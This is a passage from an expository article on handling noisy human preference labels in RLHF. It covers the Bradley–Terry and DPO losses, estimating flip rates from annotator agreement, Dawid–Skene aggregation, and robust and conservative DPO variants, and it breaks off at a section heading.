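# When to collect another human judgment instead of reweighting noisy preference labels

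## Noisy preference labels and what can be done about them

A preference label records one person's judgment about which of two responses from a language model is better. Developers collect these labels in large numbers because a model first trained to predict text is liable to reproduce whatever that text contained, and because people can pick the better of two answers far more easily than they can write a good one or define "good" in a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant procedure for using the labels to change a model's behavior. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps: annotators rank possible outputs; developers combine the rankings wherever several people judged the same output; they train a reward model on the rankings to score any output; and they train the language model further to make high-scoring outputs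 more likely.

Many preference labels are mistaken, careless or open to dispute. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite agreement of about 63 percent between researchers at Anthropic and their crowd workers, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A team that doubts a label can use an algorithm to change its weight in training, at almost no cost, or pay someone to judge the pair of responses again.

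### From a prompt to a training signal

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the developer's model writes two responses. Response A says in two sentences to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, and soak it in detergent. Response B gives the same steps as a numbered list and adds a paragraph on why hot water makes the stain worse. An annotator reads both and picks one. The prompt and its two responses are a preference pair, and the annotator's choice is the label.

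Annotators record their preferences on different scales. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training. The resulting data contain only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so a strong preference can't be distinguished from a weak one.

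A reward model is a second model that learns from these records to give any response a numerical score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a proxy for human preferences. Developers use it to select training data, steer reinforcement learning, and rank candidate answers once the language model is deployed, so an error in the labels can affect several of these uses.

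The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of response A to that prompt, and A ≻ B means that the annotator prefers A to B. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the annotator picks A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher than B, that rises to 73 percent, and if A scores 3 points higher, it rises to 95 percent.

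The formula assumes that every response has a fixed true score, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). Under these assumptions, some labels will favor the lower-scoring response, but only when the two scores are close. When the scores differ by 5, fewer than one label in a hundred should do so. The formula has no term for mistakes that also happen on easy pairs, such as an annotator hitting the wrong key one time in twenty.

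In reward modeling, a response is also typically compared with only one other response, and only once, so the reward model has to infer its score from labels on similar responses. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model.

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded labels become as probable as possible. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one (winner and loser). The reward model's loss on a pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, averages this loss over the dataset:

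L = −log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters θ, assigns to response y. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Each β log term acts as a score that is high when training has made a response more likely. The margin is the difference between the two scores.

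The DPO loss scales each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), so a pair has more influence on training when the model ranks it against its label. The factor is 0.12 when the model ranks the pair as the label does, with a margin of 2, and 0.88, about seven times as large, when the model ranks it the other way, with a margin of −2. This is efficient if the label is right, because training concentrates on what the model has yet to learn, but it also makes training concentrate on labels that are wrong.

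### Four ways a label can mislead

Say the record for the wine stain shows B as the chosen response. At least four different histories could lie behind it.

A preference label may be wrong because the annotator preferred A but pressed the wrong key. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The researchers tended to attribute errors to fatigue and hasty shortcuts, whereas much of the published literature focuses on crowd workers who game the task. Accidental errors occur in both directions. They shrink the score differences that a model learns, but do not reverse them as long as the errors stay in the minority.

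Noisy labels can also come from an annotator who picks the longer response without reading either one, and does the same for every pair that afternoon. Carelessness that follows a rule does more harm than random slips, because a model can learn the rule. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people also give answers when they have no opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Some of that change may come from losing real opinions along with the noise, since removing an annotator also removes their considered answers.

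A third possibility is that the annotator had no reason to prefer A or B, but the form didn't allow a tie. Wang and colleagues give a real example of two nearly equal responses to a request for help with a running routine. One asked, "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asked what kind of program the user wanted. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1 percent among closely matched models on leaderboards that allow ties. Without that option, annotators who would have chosen a tie must pick between A and B almost at random.

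Finally, annotators may disagree because their preferences differ. One careful reader wants the explanation, while another, just as careful, wants only two sentences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found opposed preferences in 39 percent of pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. They traced more than three quarters of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity and vague prompts, and concluded that most disagreement is taste rather than error. The disagreement rates are better supported than that conclusion. They developed their categories by reading the pairs afterwards, and included none for a slip or an unread response. A reader who looks for a sensible reason to prefer either answer will often find one, whether or not the annotator had it in mind.

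A label can be wrong only if there is a right answer, and Coyne shows that what counts as right depends on the annotators' role. If annotators stand in for the designers, the designers may overrule any label they dislike. If annotators supply evidence about a fact, a dissenting label is probably an error. If they speak for the public, a careful dissenting label is part of the result. The flip rate ε (the probability that a label names the response that is not truly preferred) and annotator accuracy p = 1 − ε have clear meanings in the first two cases, but not when there is a tie or the public is evenly divided.

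Suppose a hundred annotators split evenly over the wine stain. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split fits three populations equally well: people who all answer at random, two camps with firm and opposite views, and people who all see a tie but have to choose. Collecting more votes of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Asking each person twice identifies the firm camps, because their members repeat themselves while everyone else contradicts their first answer half the time. Adding a "no preference" button then separates people who see a tie from people who answer at random. The proof assumes the second answer is independent of the first, so an annotator who remembers the pair will seem to have a firmer preference than they do.

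### The choices for a doubtful label

| Choice | Effect on training | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | The pair counts in full | Errors are few, or fall evenly on both sides |
| Lower its weight | The pair pulls less | The signs of doubt pick out wrong labels more often than correct labels on unusual pairs |
| Reverse it | The pair pulls the other way | One response is truly better, and the model's ranking is more reliable here than the annotator's |
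| Drop the pair | No effect | Other pairs cover the same ground |
| Buy another label on the pair | The combined labels replace the single one | The new annotator beats chance and does not share the first one's mistake |
| Buy a first label on a new pair | The dataset grows and the doubtful label stays | The model lacks variety more than it lacks accuracy |

The first four rows are all settings of a single weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every label a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the recorded label to w·p⁺ + (1 − w)·p⁻, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities, under the model's current scores, that the true preference agrees and disagrees with the label, respectively. The label counts in full at w = 1 and in reverse at w = 0. At w = ½ the expression equals one half whatever the scores are, so the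 model learns nothing from the pair, which has the same effect as dropping it. Reweighting means changing the weight of an existing label in any of these ways.

Reweighting can work because other labels provide evidence about whether a given label is wrong. If thousands of other records favor full answers over evasive ones, a record that favors the evasive answer is suspect. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in shuffled order and averaged their margins. In one of the pairs with strongly negative margins, the annotator had chosen the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sound study tips. Reversing the labels on the fifth of the data with the lowest average margins improved the reward model.

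Reweighting relies entirely on the labels already collected and a model fitted to them, which is both its strength and its weakness. If most annotators picked the longer answer without reading, the model will learn to favor length and will mark as suspect the label from the person who read both answers. Luo and colleagues note an extreme form of this problem: reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves their objective unchanged. The method can distinguish these two cases only by assuming that most labels are reliable, an assumption built in by starting from an ordinary DPO fit.

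Another human judgment adds a new observation to the dataset. Suppose the model and the first label together give B an even chance of being the better answer. If a new annotator with accuracy 0.75 also picks B, that chance rises to 75 percent; if the annotator picks A, it falls to 25. This calculation assumes that the two annotators err independently, which they don't when the task itself is at fault. Harvey and colleagues distinguish annotator errors from instructions too vague to settle the answer and from items that lack the necessary information. When the instructions are vague, relabeling repeats the same confusion, and the money is better spent on rewriting them. Where opinion is divided, another label records one more person's preference.

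Buying another label for an old pair means buying one fewer for a new pair. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, examined when repeated labeling improves data from imperfect labelers and found that buying extra labels selectively brings a substantial benefit for some combinations of label quality and cost. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, considered several ways to spend a budget of 12,000 labels on language tasks such as sentiment classification. The budget could cover 12,000 examples once each, with or without an algorithm to clean the labels afterwards; 4,000 examples three times each; or 10,000 examples once each, with two more labels for each of the 1,000 that looked most doubtful.

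### The order of decisions

A practitioner makes these choices in a fairly fixed order, because each calculation needs a figure from the one before. The first step is to measure the noise, because a team can't estimate the value of any remedy until it knows roughly how large ε is and how much of the disagreement is divided opinion. Public data seldom help with this. *Whose Gold?* (2026) had to set aside two well-known collections, one because no two annotators rated the same item and the other because it was published with only combined scores. A team will usually have to pay for repeated labels on a small sample of its own pairs.

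The choice between labeling a new pair and getting a second label on an old one also depends on ρ, the cost of obtaining a new unlabeled pair divided by the cost of one label. When a model writes both responses to a prompt already on file, ρ is close to zero and a new pair costs little more than a second label, but when an expert must write the prompt, the second label may be better value. Collecting labels also takes time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller human-data contract as about $500,000 over six weeks, with much of the early material discarded. It also stresses that labels are most useful on responses from the current model, so a correction loses some of its value if the model has changed by the time it arrives. Many open datasets avoid the expense by taking their labels from AI models, though leading labs still guard their human preference data as a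 competitive advantage.

With a noise estimate and a price per label, the team can choose which pairs to have judged again. The most useful are those where a new answer would change what the model learns. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide, because a near-tie stays uncertain however many people judge it. The team can stop when the expected gain from the next label falls below its price, or below the gain from spending the money on a new pair. The team also needs to check the changes the algorithm made without human review, because the remaining pairs won't show whether it discarded correct labels. To do this, the team pays people to judge a random sample, drawn with known probabilities, that includes pairs the algorithm dropped, reversed or down-weighted.

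## Measuring the noise with a small repeated-label sample

A few hundred pairs, each judged by several people, are enough for a first estimate of the flip rate if the team draws them at random from its training data. Sampling only pairs that look doubtful would overstate the noise, and sampling only clear ones would understate it.

One workable design is to collect four labels for each of 300 pairs and have the same annotators judge 50 of those pairs again a few days later. This takes 1,400 labels in total, which is under 5 percent of a 30,000-label project. The annotators should come from the usual pool, use the usual form and answer without seeing each other's choices. The team also needs to record who gave each label, because an average can't show whether the errors come from everyone or from two people.

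### From agreement to a flip rate

Take two annotators with the same flip rate ε, whose errors are independent, so that a slip by one makes a slip by the other no more likely. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate a is therefore

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Multiplying out gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)². If the annotators do better than chance, it follows that

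ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73 percent corresponds to a flip rate of about 16 percent, and agreement of 63 percent to about 25 percent. Two annotators disagree more often than either one makes a mistake, because a mistake by either can cause a disagreement.

Many papers report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If annotators choose each response half the time, kappa equals 2a − 1, and a reader can put its square root into the formula.

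The estimated flip rate is less precise than it looks. If two people label 300 pairs and agree on 73 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for their agreement runs from about 68 to 78 percent, which puts the flip rate between 13 and 20 percent. With only 50 pairs and the same agreement, the range for the flip rate would be 8 to 27 percent, which is too wide to guide a budget.

The table shows how much agreement varied across three recent studies, alongside the older figure for Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. Annotators for *ReFigBench* (2026) compared scientific figures that models had rebuilt as editable slides. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*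 (2026), eight people judged which of two captions better fitted an image.

| What people compared | Agreement | Flip rate if the formula holds |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt figures, 154 pairs (*ReFigBench*) | 59.1% | 29% |
| Chat responses, researchers against crowd workers | about 63% | 25% |
| Research reports, 5,651 pairs (Lv and colleagues) | 71.4% | 17% |
| Image captions (*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*) | 95% | 3% |

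The lowest figure, 59.1 percent, is also the least certain. With 154 pairs, the flip rate could be anywhere from 21 to 42 percent. Ties were frequent in that study, and if it counted them as a third answer, the two-way formula doesn't apply to this figure.

Much of the spread in the table comes from differences between the pairs rather than between the people judging them, so a rate borrowed from another project reflects that project's pairs. In many of the caption pairs, the two captions differed widely in quality. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, because easy comparisons would have taught their model little. Published rates may also describe data that someone has already cleaned. Zhang and colleagues note that the public release of HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,000 rated pairs, leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

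### Annotators of unequal accuracy

The formula assumes that both annotators are equally good, which is doubtful when one is a researcher and the other a crowd worker. If annotators i and j have accuracies p_i and p_j, they agree with probability a_ij = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j), which rearranges to

2a_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

Each factor on the right measures how much better than chance an annotator is, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for always being right. One agreement rate isn't enough to determine both factors. For example, 63 percent agreement could come from two annotators who are each right 75 percent of the time, or from a researcher who is right 90 percent of the time and a crowd worker who is right 66 percent of the time.

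A third annotator resolves this, since three people yield three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 0.75 of the pairs, 1 and 3 on 0.70, and 2 and 3 on 0.65. The three values of 2a − 1 are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Multiplying the two that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of annotator 1's factor:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.3 = 0.667

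So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.816 and p₁ is 0.908. The same steps give 0.806 for annotator 2 and 0.745 for annotator 3, without anyone supplying a correct answer.

*Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) derives confidence intervals for this calculation. If the three annotators in the example all label the same 300 pairs, the margin of error on each accuracy estimate is about 7 percentage points either way. That is enough to rank annotator 1 above annotator 3, but not firmly above annotator 2. The calculation becomes unreliable when an annotator is close to guessing, because it then divides one number near zero by another.

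### Three labels, and the Dawid–Skene method

So far we have assumed that an annotator is equally likely to err whichever response is better. A more general noise model has three unknowns: how often response B is better, the error rate when B is better, and the error rate when A is better. With one label per pair, the team can observe only the share of labels that favor B.

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, show that the share of labels favoring one response reveals little about how often annotators err. Suppose 70 percent of the labels on a group of similar pairs favor B. B may always be better, with annotators erring 30 percent of the time. Or B may be better in 70 percent of the pairs, with annotators erring 10 percent of the time on those and 23.3 percent of the time on the rest. Both explanations predict the same share of labels favoring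 B.

Identifying the noise pattern provably requires three informative labels per item, and three are enough. For a two-way choice, a label is informative if it depends at least somewhat on which response is better. The requirement is three roughly because two labels per pair give only two independent frequencies, while three labels give three, which matches the number of unknowns. The proof assumes that labels on an item are independent once the true answer is fixed and that they all come from the same noise pattern. As with reweighting, the team must also assume that most labels beat chance, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with every answer reversed.

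Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, object that it is hard to check whether a real annotator is informative in this sense. They dropped that condition and found that identification takes 2C − 1 labels per item, where C is the number of possible answers. That is again three labels for a two-way choice, but five if annotators can also choose a tie.

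In these theorems, "identify" means that the exact frequencies of each voting pattern would determine the answer. A team can learn those frequencies only by pooling many pairs with the same noise. Three votes on one pair don't reveal that pair's error rate, and a few hundred pairs aren't enough for the general case. For example, suppose that in one dataset B is better half the time and every label has a 20 percent chance of error. In a second dataset, B is better 60 percent of the time, and annotators err on 25.5 percent of those pairs and 13.3 percent of the others. Two labels per pair can't distinguish these datasets. With three labels, the share of pairs with three votes for B is 26.0 percent in the first and 24.9 percent in the second, a gap that would take thousands of pairs to detect.

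Preventing the asymmetry is easier than correcting for it. If each annotator sees the two responses in a separately randomized order, a habit of picking the first one affects both responses equally, and the simpler formulas hold again.

For more than three annotators, or people who each labeled different pairs, the standard tool is a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It gives every annotator a confusion matrix, a small table of how often that person reports each answer when each answer is true. Nobody knows the true answers, so the method alternates between two estimates:

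1. Start with the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers to fill in that person's confusion matrix, and count how common each answer is.
3. Use the matrices to recompute the probability of each answer on each pair, giving more weight to annotators who have proved accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving. The implementation in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) stops when the likelihood changes by less than one in a million.

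*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that the outcome is a weighted vote. When an annotator is equally likely to err in either direction, the weight is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For the three annotators above, the weights are 2.29, 1.43 and 1.07. If the best annotator picks A and the other two pick B, B still wins because 1.43 + 1.07 exceeds 2.29, but the chance that B is right is only 55 percent. If the weakest annotator dissents instead, the chance that the majority is right is 93 percent, yet a plain majority vote would record both pairs as two to one.

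*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows that Dawid–Skene estimates annotators' abilities accurately when its model is right, but cautions that it can lose accuracy when the model is wrong, whereas majority voting is robust. The basic version treats all items as equally hard. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) describes an extension called GLAD that estimates each item's difficulty along with each worker's skill. Joglekar and colleagues add that Dawid–Skene's alternating procedure may not find the best solution and doesn't provide confidence intervals.

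### What the agreement formulas miss

Suppose annotators never make mistakes, but on each pair 80 percent of people prefer one response and 20 percent prefer the other. Two annotators will agree 68 percent of the time, and the formula will give a flip rate of 20 percent. That 20 percent is the share of people with the minority preference, not an error rate.

A shared bias instead makes the formula underestimate the error rate. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs every annotator prefers the worse response because it is longer, while on the other pairs each annotator errs independently 10 percent of the time. Agreement is then 86 percent and the formula returns a flip rate of 8 percent, although 28 percent of the labels are wrong. Adding annotators from the same pool won't reveal the bias, and Dawid–Skene, like reweighting, will give a low weight to a lone careful annotator who isn't misled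 by length.

To find a shared bias, the team needs judgments from people who are unlikely to share it. *Whose Gold?* compared expert and crowd annotators on 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of those pairs. Either different standards or ordinary noise could produce that result. If all four annotators erred independently 18 percent of the time, two unanimous groups would contradict each other on about 9 percent of pairs. A better test is to compare agreement within each group with agreement between the groups on the same pairs. If people in a group share a standard, or a bias, they'll agree with each other more than with outsiders.

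Agreement rates also can't distinguish scattered slips from a core of disputed pairs, and a third label doesn't help, because with three votes on a two-way choice the agreement rate already fixes the share of unanimous pairs. Four votes do help. Here are two imaginary datasets, both with 68 percent agreement:

| Dataset | 4–0 votes | 3–1 votes | 2–2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label has a 20% chance of error | 41% | 44% | 15% |
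| Everyone agrees on 36% of pairs; opinion splits evenly on the rest | 44% | 32% | 24% |

Among 300 pairs, the first dataset should contain about 46 even splits and the second about 72, a difference too large to be chance. An excess of even splits shows that disagreement is concentrated in particular pairs. The 50 repeated pairs and a "no preference" button then help to separate firm preferences from ties and guesses. If annotators are guessing on pairs that do have a correct answer, the flip rate is 32 percent, well above the 20 percent the formula gives.

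### Evidence from MultiPref and from repeated ratings

MultiPref is the largest public dataset with four labels per pair. Two experts and two ordinary crowd workers judged each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 227 annotators took part and that 26 percent of their answers were ties. *Whose Gold?* found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. That figure can't go into the two-way formula because it includes cases where one expert chose a tie and the other a preference.

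Zhang and colleagues studied what annotators disagreed about in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each response in a pair from 1 to 5, so the team used the difference between the two scores as the preference. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where every answer was a tie or a slight preference. By this measure, 39 percent of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Requiring a strong preference on both sides lowered the rates to 11 and 15 percent. These stricter rates are a safer guide to how often annotators firmly disagree, since a slight preference may be little more than a forced guess.

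To explain the disagreements, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, appearing in 38 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Format appeared in 20 and 32 percent, respectively, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading in 20 and 22 percent. In 14 and 24 percent, one of the responses contained an error or had broken down. These last pairs matter most for relabeling, because they often have a right answer that an annotator missed. The percentages are rough, since the three labelers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

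Ghafouri and colleagues checked for a different kind of noise, inconsistency within one person's ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, someone gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a close paraphrase. The researchers collected pairs of similar items rated by the same person and found gaps of 15 points or more, which they counted as inconsistent, in 20 percent of the PRISM pairs and 36 percent of the PluriHarms pairs.

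Inconsistency was widespread among the PluriHarms annotators. The median annotator was inconsistent on 37 percent of comparisons, close to the overall rate, and neither demographics nor ideology predicted who would be inconsistent. The less consistent half rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. That would violate the assumption that errors are equally likely in either direction, though part of the gap may be an artifact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Scores out of 100 also drift more easily than a choice between two responses, so these rates shouldn't be read as flip rates for preference pairs.

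### Matching the remedy to the pattern

If errors cluster by person, the team should retrain or replace those annotators before it buys more labels from them. It needs enough data to be fair. An annotator with 40 labels in the sample and a true agreement rate of 70 percent will show anything from 56 to 84 percent by luck alone. Joglekar and colleagues make the same point with a worker who gets one task wrong out of three and another who gets ten wrong out of thirty. The estimated error rates are identical, but only the second gives much reason for concern, and dismissing good workers earns an employer a bad name. (Methods that estimate worker quality from single labels come up later, with the choice between old and new pairs.)

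The usual way to screen annotators is to check their labels against an expert's, but this is slow for preference data. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) modeled an annotator who judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. On three datasets full of close comparisons, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell good work from bad. They recommend giving annotators some pairs twice instead. If careful people always repeat their choice, someone with carefulness η will do so with probability (1 + η) / 2, so a person who repeats 90 percent of their choices was careful about 80 percent of the time. However, this test can't detect a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer response.

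Questions with known answers can catch that person. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary items, and that a few tens to a hundred are enough. In their test with 90 annotators recruited online, mistakes on disguised questions separated good annotators from poor ones better than mistakes on items that told people which option to select. They chose as questions the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. A team that copies this method should have a person review the list and add cases where the shorter response is clearly better. Otherwise, an annotator who shares the reward model's bias toward longer responses will pass this test too.

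When accidental errors are scattered across annotators and pairs, there is no particular annotator to screen out. Relabeling works best in this case because a new annotator is unlikely to repeat the same error. If the same instruction or type of prompt keeps producing disagreement, the team should rewrite the instruction before relabeling.

When annotators disagree, the team should record how the votes split. A majority label turns a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote into the same training example, so the reward model learns to be more confident than the annotators were. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict majority scores on HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and by 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in both directions. Training on every individual label did not fix this, because a model that gives each response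 a single score can't represent disagreement. A model that predicted a spread of scores was markedly better at recognizing contested pairs. A team can train such a model only if it has kept the individual votes.

### Whether a dissenting label is an error

Two projects illustrate Coyne's point that what counts as an error depends on the annotators' role. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wanted annotators to reproduce the researchers' own preferences, and tended not to hire applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. They would have had good reason to treat disagreement as error. A team at Anthropic instead treated annotators as a source of independent evidence, letting crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves without filtering them by agreement.

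Some researchers give annotators authority, so that a label counts because of who gave it, whether or not it tracks any fact. The case for this is strongest on questions with no correct answer, such as how blunt a model should be, where the people who will live with the system have a claim to be heard. One objection is that nobody has given crowd workers a mandate. Coyne accepts this for a lone annotator, and argues that a group can acquire authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to abide by its decisions. Few commercial annotation pools meet either condition, so it is more plausible to treat most existing labels as evidence than as authoritative.

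Disagreement between annotators may mean that someone made an error or that their preferences differ. When they disagree about whether a response contains a false statement, the team should relabel the pair or ask an expert. When the question is what users prefer, the split of votes is the finding, and a high agreement rate doesn't prove quality. Coyne recommends having annotators judge factual accuracy and preference separately. He also suggests that vague instructions may explain some of the low agreement in published work, because people told to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own.

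Screening annotators with repeated pairs is fair to people with unusual tastes, because it checks only whether they give the same answer each time. A cutoff based on agreement with the majority would remove those people along with the careless ones. The agreement rate would rise, but the remaining labels would reflect the public's preferences less accurately.

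## What reweighting can recover from one label per pair

Reweighting can recover much of the overall pattern in noisy preferences, but it can't reliably identify which labels are wrong. The simplest methods apply one correction to every pair. Others give each pair its own weight, and a few recent ones weight individual words.

### One correction for every pair

Suppose a team has estimated its flip rate ε but doesn't know which labels are wrong. Let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss on a pair, where m is the margin in the direction of the label. L(−m) is then the loss the pair would have with the opposite label. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

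L_conservative = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m)

Label smoothing treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right, so the model stops widening the margin on a pair once σ(m) reaches 1 − ε.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) points out that smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't undo the noise. If careful annotators would always pick B on a group of similar pairs, a 20 percent flip rate leaves 80 percent of the labels favoring B. Plain DPO learns to prefer B with 80 percent probability. Conservative DPO learns 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because it smooths labels that the noise has already pulled toward 50 percent.

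Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

L_robust = [ (1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

If flips are random and ε is correct, this loss equals the clean DPO loss on average. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a model ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 1. The clean loss is L(1) = 0.313, and the loss with the label flipped is L(−1) = 1.313.

| Loss | If the label is right (80%) | If the label is flipped (20%) | Average |
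|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| Robust DPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

Robust DPO's correction for flipped labels makes its results vary more with which labels happened to flip, because a flip changes its loss by 1.67, compared with 1.00 for plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues also derive the weight each pair gets in the gradient: σ(−m) in plain DPO, σ(−m) − ε in conservative DPO, and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) in robust DPO. Robust DPO therefore gives more weight to every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on the right ones being in the majority. Its weight does not approach zero as the margin grows, so a model flexible enough to memorize single pairs can keep lowering the loss by widening their margins indefinitely.

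In their main test, the researchers had a small language model continue movie reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier standing in for the true preference. They flipped 40 percent of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels. With the noisy labels, plain DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. The test was favorable because the noise was exactly what the formula assumes and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

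Using the wrong value of ε can make estimates less accurate. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flipped labels, plain DPO estimated the true preferences with a relative error of 0.162. Robust DPO, which still assumed some noise, had a relative error of 0.445.

Some loss functions don't need ε at all. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) always equals the same constant K. One example is ℓ(m) = σ(−m), where K = 1. Random flips turn the average loss into

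(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

Noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant, so whichever model has the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest on noisy ones. This guarantee covers the order in which the model ranks responses, but not the size of the margins. The researchers prove that getting the order right is enough for training to improve on the starting model.

### What a noisy label is worth

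Removing the bias doesn't restore the information that the flips destroyed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO's estimation error is at most proportional to

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(D / n)

where n is the number of labels and D is the number of parameters. With clean labels the first factor is 1. To find how many clean labels give the same bound, set the two expressions equal:

n_clean = n (1 − 2ε)²

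At a flip rate of 30 percent, each label counts for 0.4² = 16 percent of a clean one, so 30,000 labels are equivalent to 4,800 clean ones. The earlier estimate of the flip rate ε used the same factor, with (1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1. If the assumptions behind that formula hold, a team can calculate the factor directly from a, the rate at which two annotators agree.

| Flip rate ε | Agreement between two annotators | Worth of one label, in clean labels |
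|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.04 |

The formula comes from an upper bound that could be too pessimistic, but a direct calculation of how much a label reveals about a pair's margin (its Fisher information) suggests that it isn't. For evenly matched pairs, random flips multiply that information by exactly (1 − 2ε)². The loss is greater for clearer pairs. With a flip rate of 30 percent and a true margin of 2, a label carries only 7 percent as much information about the margin as a clean one. A better loss function can't recover the lost information when the flips are random, because it is no longer in the data.

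### A separate weight for each pair

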